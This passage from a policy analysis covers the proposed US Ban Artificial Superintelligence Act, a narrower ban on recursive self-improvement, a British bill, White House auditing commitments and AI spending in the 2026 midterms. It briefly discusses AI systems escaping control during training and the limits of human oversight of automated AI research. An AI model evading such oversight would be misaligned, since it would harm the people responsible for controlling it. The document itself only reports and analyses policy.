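Del Schlangen argues in the libertarian magazine Reason that the Act would outlaw AI models that companies already use. His best evidence is the sponsors' statement, made when they released the bill, that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. Both abilities are on the Act's list of banned traits. Schlangen writes that a model that can automate research falls under the ban however fast it works, even if one could dispute whether AI has "greatly" accelerated research.

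He is probably right about the text. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he is enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. The sponsors could also reply that the department would remove dangerous abilities from a model instead of destroying it, but developers cannot yet do this reliably, and a model that can find a security flaw to fix it can usually exploit it too. Some supporters would say the bill's purpose is to take the strongest models out of use, which is a reasonable view if they think companies have already lost control of them. Withdrawing those models is also a much larger demand than FLI's statement, which people could sign without giving up any existing product.

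Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness in criminal law generally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. An engineer may find it hard to judge what "could lead to" superintelligence, so the recklessness standard could deter people from harmless work. Yet a law that punished only intentional violations would not cover the disaster FLI most fears, because no company intends to lose control of its AI.

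Some people who share many of FLI's concerns also rejected the Act. Gary Marcus signed the pause letter in 2023 and has asked the Senate for an AI agency. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that the country may need a pause, perhaps for several years, but opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said the sponsors deserved credit but he wanted "a more measured approach".

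FLI itself was restrained about the Act. On September 24, the day after the launch, Aguirre (2026) called on every country in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* to require licenses before both development and release, make companies liable and executives criminally liable, and halt recursive self-improvement. The Act contains versions of several of these measures, but Aguirre did not mention it. He was responding to events at the United Nations, so the omission does not mean that FLI opposed the bill, but it would be an odd omission if FLI regarded the bill as its own.

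Roll Call names no Republican sponsor, but Republicans have put their names to narrower bills. Hawley's testing bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, dates from September 29, 2025. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Republicans in Congress are therefore willing to discuss AI that escapes control, but so far they have preferred tests and off-switches to a ban.

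### A narrower ban on self-improvement

Casar soon began to promote a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI). On November 6, the day after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's faster progress, he posted "Ban RSI". In an interview released on November 11, he said that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority for the new Congress and might win some Republican votes.

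This would be easier to defend than the full Act because only a few companies are close to automating their own research, and the public could keep every product it already uses. It would also directly address the danger that worries FLI most. In October, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, had called for bans on both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement.

However, nobody has settled what a law would forbid. When the interviewer asked how his ban would work, Casar referred to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. An engineer who asks a chatbot to fix an error in training software is already using AI to improve AI. At the other extreme, a company might let thousands of agents design, run and judge experiments without anyone reading the results. Congress could require a person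 to approve each experiment, but people who approve hundreds of experiments a day soon stop checking them. It could instead limit the computing power that AI agents may use for research. Inspectors could measure that more easily, but a limit would do less if the agents became more efficient.

Either version would need far better information about what happens inside the companies. LaCasse reported before the election that House Democrats were planning a select committee on AI with subpoena power, and that their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was open to it. Democrats will control the House from January 2027 and could use such a committee to find out how much research AI now does by itself. Democrats on other committees that oversee AI may resist the idea.

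### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, has also proposed a ban. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) presents the British and American bills as one growing movement. In mid-September more than 70 members of the two houses of Parliament, roughly one in twenty, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. The bill will probably fail, since a bill from an ordinary member rarely becomes law against the government's wishes.

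The UK government prefers to regulate most AI "at the point of use" through existing regulators, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A medical regulator, for example, would deal with AI in hospitals. This approach has the weakness that FLI identified in the first draft of the European AI Act, because a general-purpose model has no single use and a system could escape during training, before it reaches any user.

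Sobel also chairs a parliamentary committee. Its report recommends a single AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to the summary in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Like FLI, he is trying to address both present harms and superintelligence. FLI has an office in London, but ControlAI, Andrea Miotti's group, had been recruiting British lawmakers to this cause since at least 2025 and is a more likely influence on the bill.

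### The White House accord

Trump called fears about AI a hoax on September 14. On September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for all AI), a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies.

Trump's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting in October. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the task force commissioned a study of the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models, and told Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up a system for reporting incidents. The White House announced deadlines on December 3. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum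 standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the first auditors may have to start work before the standards are set.

FLI had wanted independent auditors since its 2023 pause letter, and the accord is the first time the Trump administration has asked all these companies for them. But the letter asked for auditors who could enforce safety rules. Under the accord, the companies hire the auditors and can leave the arrangement when they like. Companies also choose their own financial auditors, who at least work under laws that punish false accounts, but that system has sometimes failed badly. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts for years before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

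Outsiders will also need to see what the auditors find, and the administration has been secretive about its earlier work on AI safety. In August it showed a few technology companies a voluntary framework for reviewing new models but did not publish the details. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked the administration to release the framework, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it, LaCasse reports.

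### Money in the midterms

AI companies and their investors had planned to use the midterms to discourage regulation. Their largest super PAC, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By mid-October 2026, it and its affiliates had spent only $28.4 million. Hashim and Irwin report that it received no new donations in the third quarter and that Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million gift after OpenAI's staff objected. Their publication, Transformer, receives money from FLI and welcomed these setbacks, but the figures come mostly from mandatory federal reports.

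Supporters of regulation spent more. AI safety groups and individual donors had put about $48 million into races in both parties, according to an analysis obtained by Axios and summarized in the International Business Times' *AI Safety Advocates Are Spending Tens of Millions* (2026). FLI, a charity, was not among them, and its "Protect What's Human" advertisements did not endorse candidates.

| Group | Position on AI rules | Money reported by late October 2026 |
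| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future and affiliates | Against most of them | $28.4 million spent, over $20 million in cash |
| AI safety groups and donors, combined | For stricter ones | About $48 million spent |
| Guardrails Alliance | For stricter ones | $11.7 million raised, including by its nonprofit |
| Tomorrow Together | For stricter ones | $4 million in planned or actual spending |
| FLI | For stricter ones | No election spending; up to $8 million for issue advertising |

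FLI justified its alliance partly by arguing that the companies could outspend any opponent. Judging by the totals, this no longer seemed true of the groups fighting over AI in elections. Much of the money supporting regulation also came from the industry, including employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network around Public First, the main rival of Leading the Future. Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of the money go toward elections.

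The most expensive fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates that the networks of Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, so the other $13 million or so presumably came from Public First's side. Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, who later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the industry gained very little from Bores's defeat.

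Both networks then mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future even spent $200,000 to support Moran, the Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Public First gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and was running for Congress in San Francisco.

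Other groups made AI a partisan issue. Tomorrow Together, which supports Democrats, bought $2.5 million of advertisements against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*). This could be awkward for FLI, because Republican senators targeted by such advertisements may come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, even if many conservatives sign FLI's statements.

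### FLI's claim of victory

Two days after the election, Kleinman (2026) wrote in *The pro-human movement is winning* that voters "in both ruby red and navy blue states" had chosen candidates who wanted to regulate AI and punished those who took Silicon Valley's money. He named no candidate or race and cited no exit poll, so nobody can check the claim directly.

The overall result is weak evidence of AI's influence on voters. Democrats won the House, but the president's party has lost House seats in nearly every midterm since the Second World War. The victories of candidates who favor regulation are also weak evidence, because by the fall politicians in both parties were calling for some kind of AI rules, and many of the winners would have held that position even if no voter had cared about it. Bores, the candidate best known for regulating the industry, lost his primary, the race in which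 AI money and AI policy mattered most.

Votes on data centers were much clearer. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states on November 3. Voters sided against data centers in almost all of them, with no candidate's party or personality to complicate the result. Kleinman listed data centers among voters' complaints, but someone who votes against one may dislike the noise or fear a higher electricity bill, and may have no opinion about superintelligence.

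Kleinman's claim about Silicon Valley's money is better supported. Donors stopped giving to Leading the Future, and Conway reportedly regretted giving at all. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which signed the Declaration, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centers and AI systems "that no one asked for". Political professionals seem to have concluded that the industry's support could hurt a candidate. They may have misjudged voters, but politicians act on what they believe voters want.

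An exit poll could test the rest of his claim by asking people, without offering a list of answers, what had decided their vote. It would then need to ask those who answered "AI" what about it worried them. Researchers could also compare the five states where FLI first advertised with similar states where it did not. In Michigan, one of the five, El-Sayed called for a ban, but one candidate's position cannot show that the advertisements worked.

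### How much FLI had to do with it

The security incidents probably did more than anything else to make Congress pay attention to losing control of AI. They were real events with identifiable victims, and they gave Hawley something to investigate. They also drew attention abroad, which FLI's American advertisements can hardly explain. A scientific panel backed by the United Nations cited the Hugging Face intrusion when it warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Warnings from Coxon and his colleagues, who knew the companies from within, then made the incidents harder to dismiss.

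Anger about data centers and fear for jobs explain why candidates thought AI could lose them votes. Bill Foster, a House Democrat, said that AI was consistently among his constituents' top concerns. Both issues made it safer for politicians to oppose AI companies, though neither leads naturally to a ban on superintelligence. Sanders had linked data centers to the wider dangers of AI in March, when he proposed halting them until Congress dealt with those dangers. FLI's alliance similarly links voters' immediate concerns to the wider dangers.

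FLI's influence is easier to find in the bills, though it varies widely among them. Hawley introduced his bill on testing more than three weeks before FLI published its Statement on Superintelligence. Coxon's resignation led to the Klobuchar talks. According to the Office of Rep. Sherman's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, wrote another House bill on catastrophic risk in consultation with Nate Soares, who co-wrote the best-selling book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sherman's office thinks that a pause is unlikely and that governments should look into catastrophic risks that almost nobody is addressing.

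The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most likely exception. Sanders already wanted to halt data centers and tax the largest AI companies, so he would almost certainly have proposed something severe after the summer's incidents, but he might not have chosen a ban on superintelligence. FLI had spent a year making that demand familiar and showing that people like Bannon would sign it, and its chair was advising Sanders in person. Soares, ControlAI and others were also making similar demands, so Sanders could have found the idea elsewhere. FLI probably influenced the content of his bill more than his decision to propose one.

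Congress has not enacted any of these proposals, and all of them will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. California passed two laws in 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate, by January 2028, independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors by January 2029. Gavin Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, signed both, perhaps because neither requires developers to be able to shut their models down.
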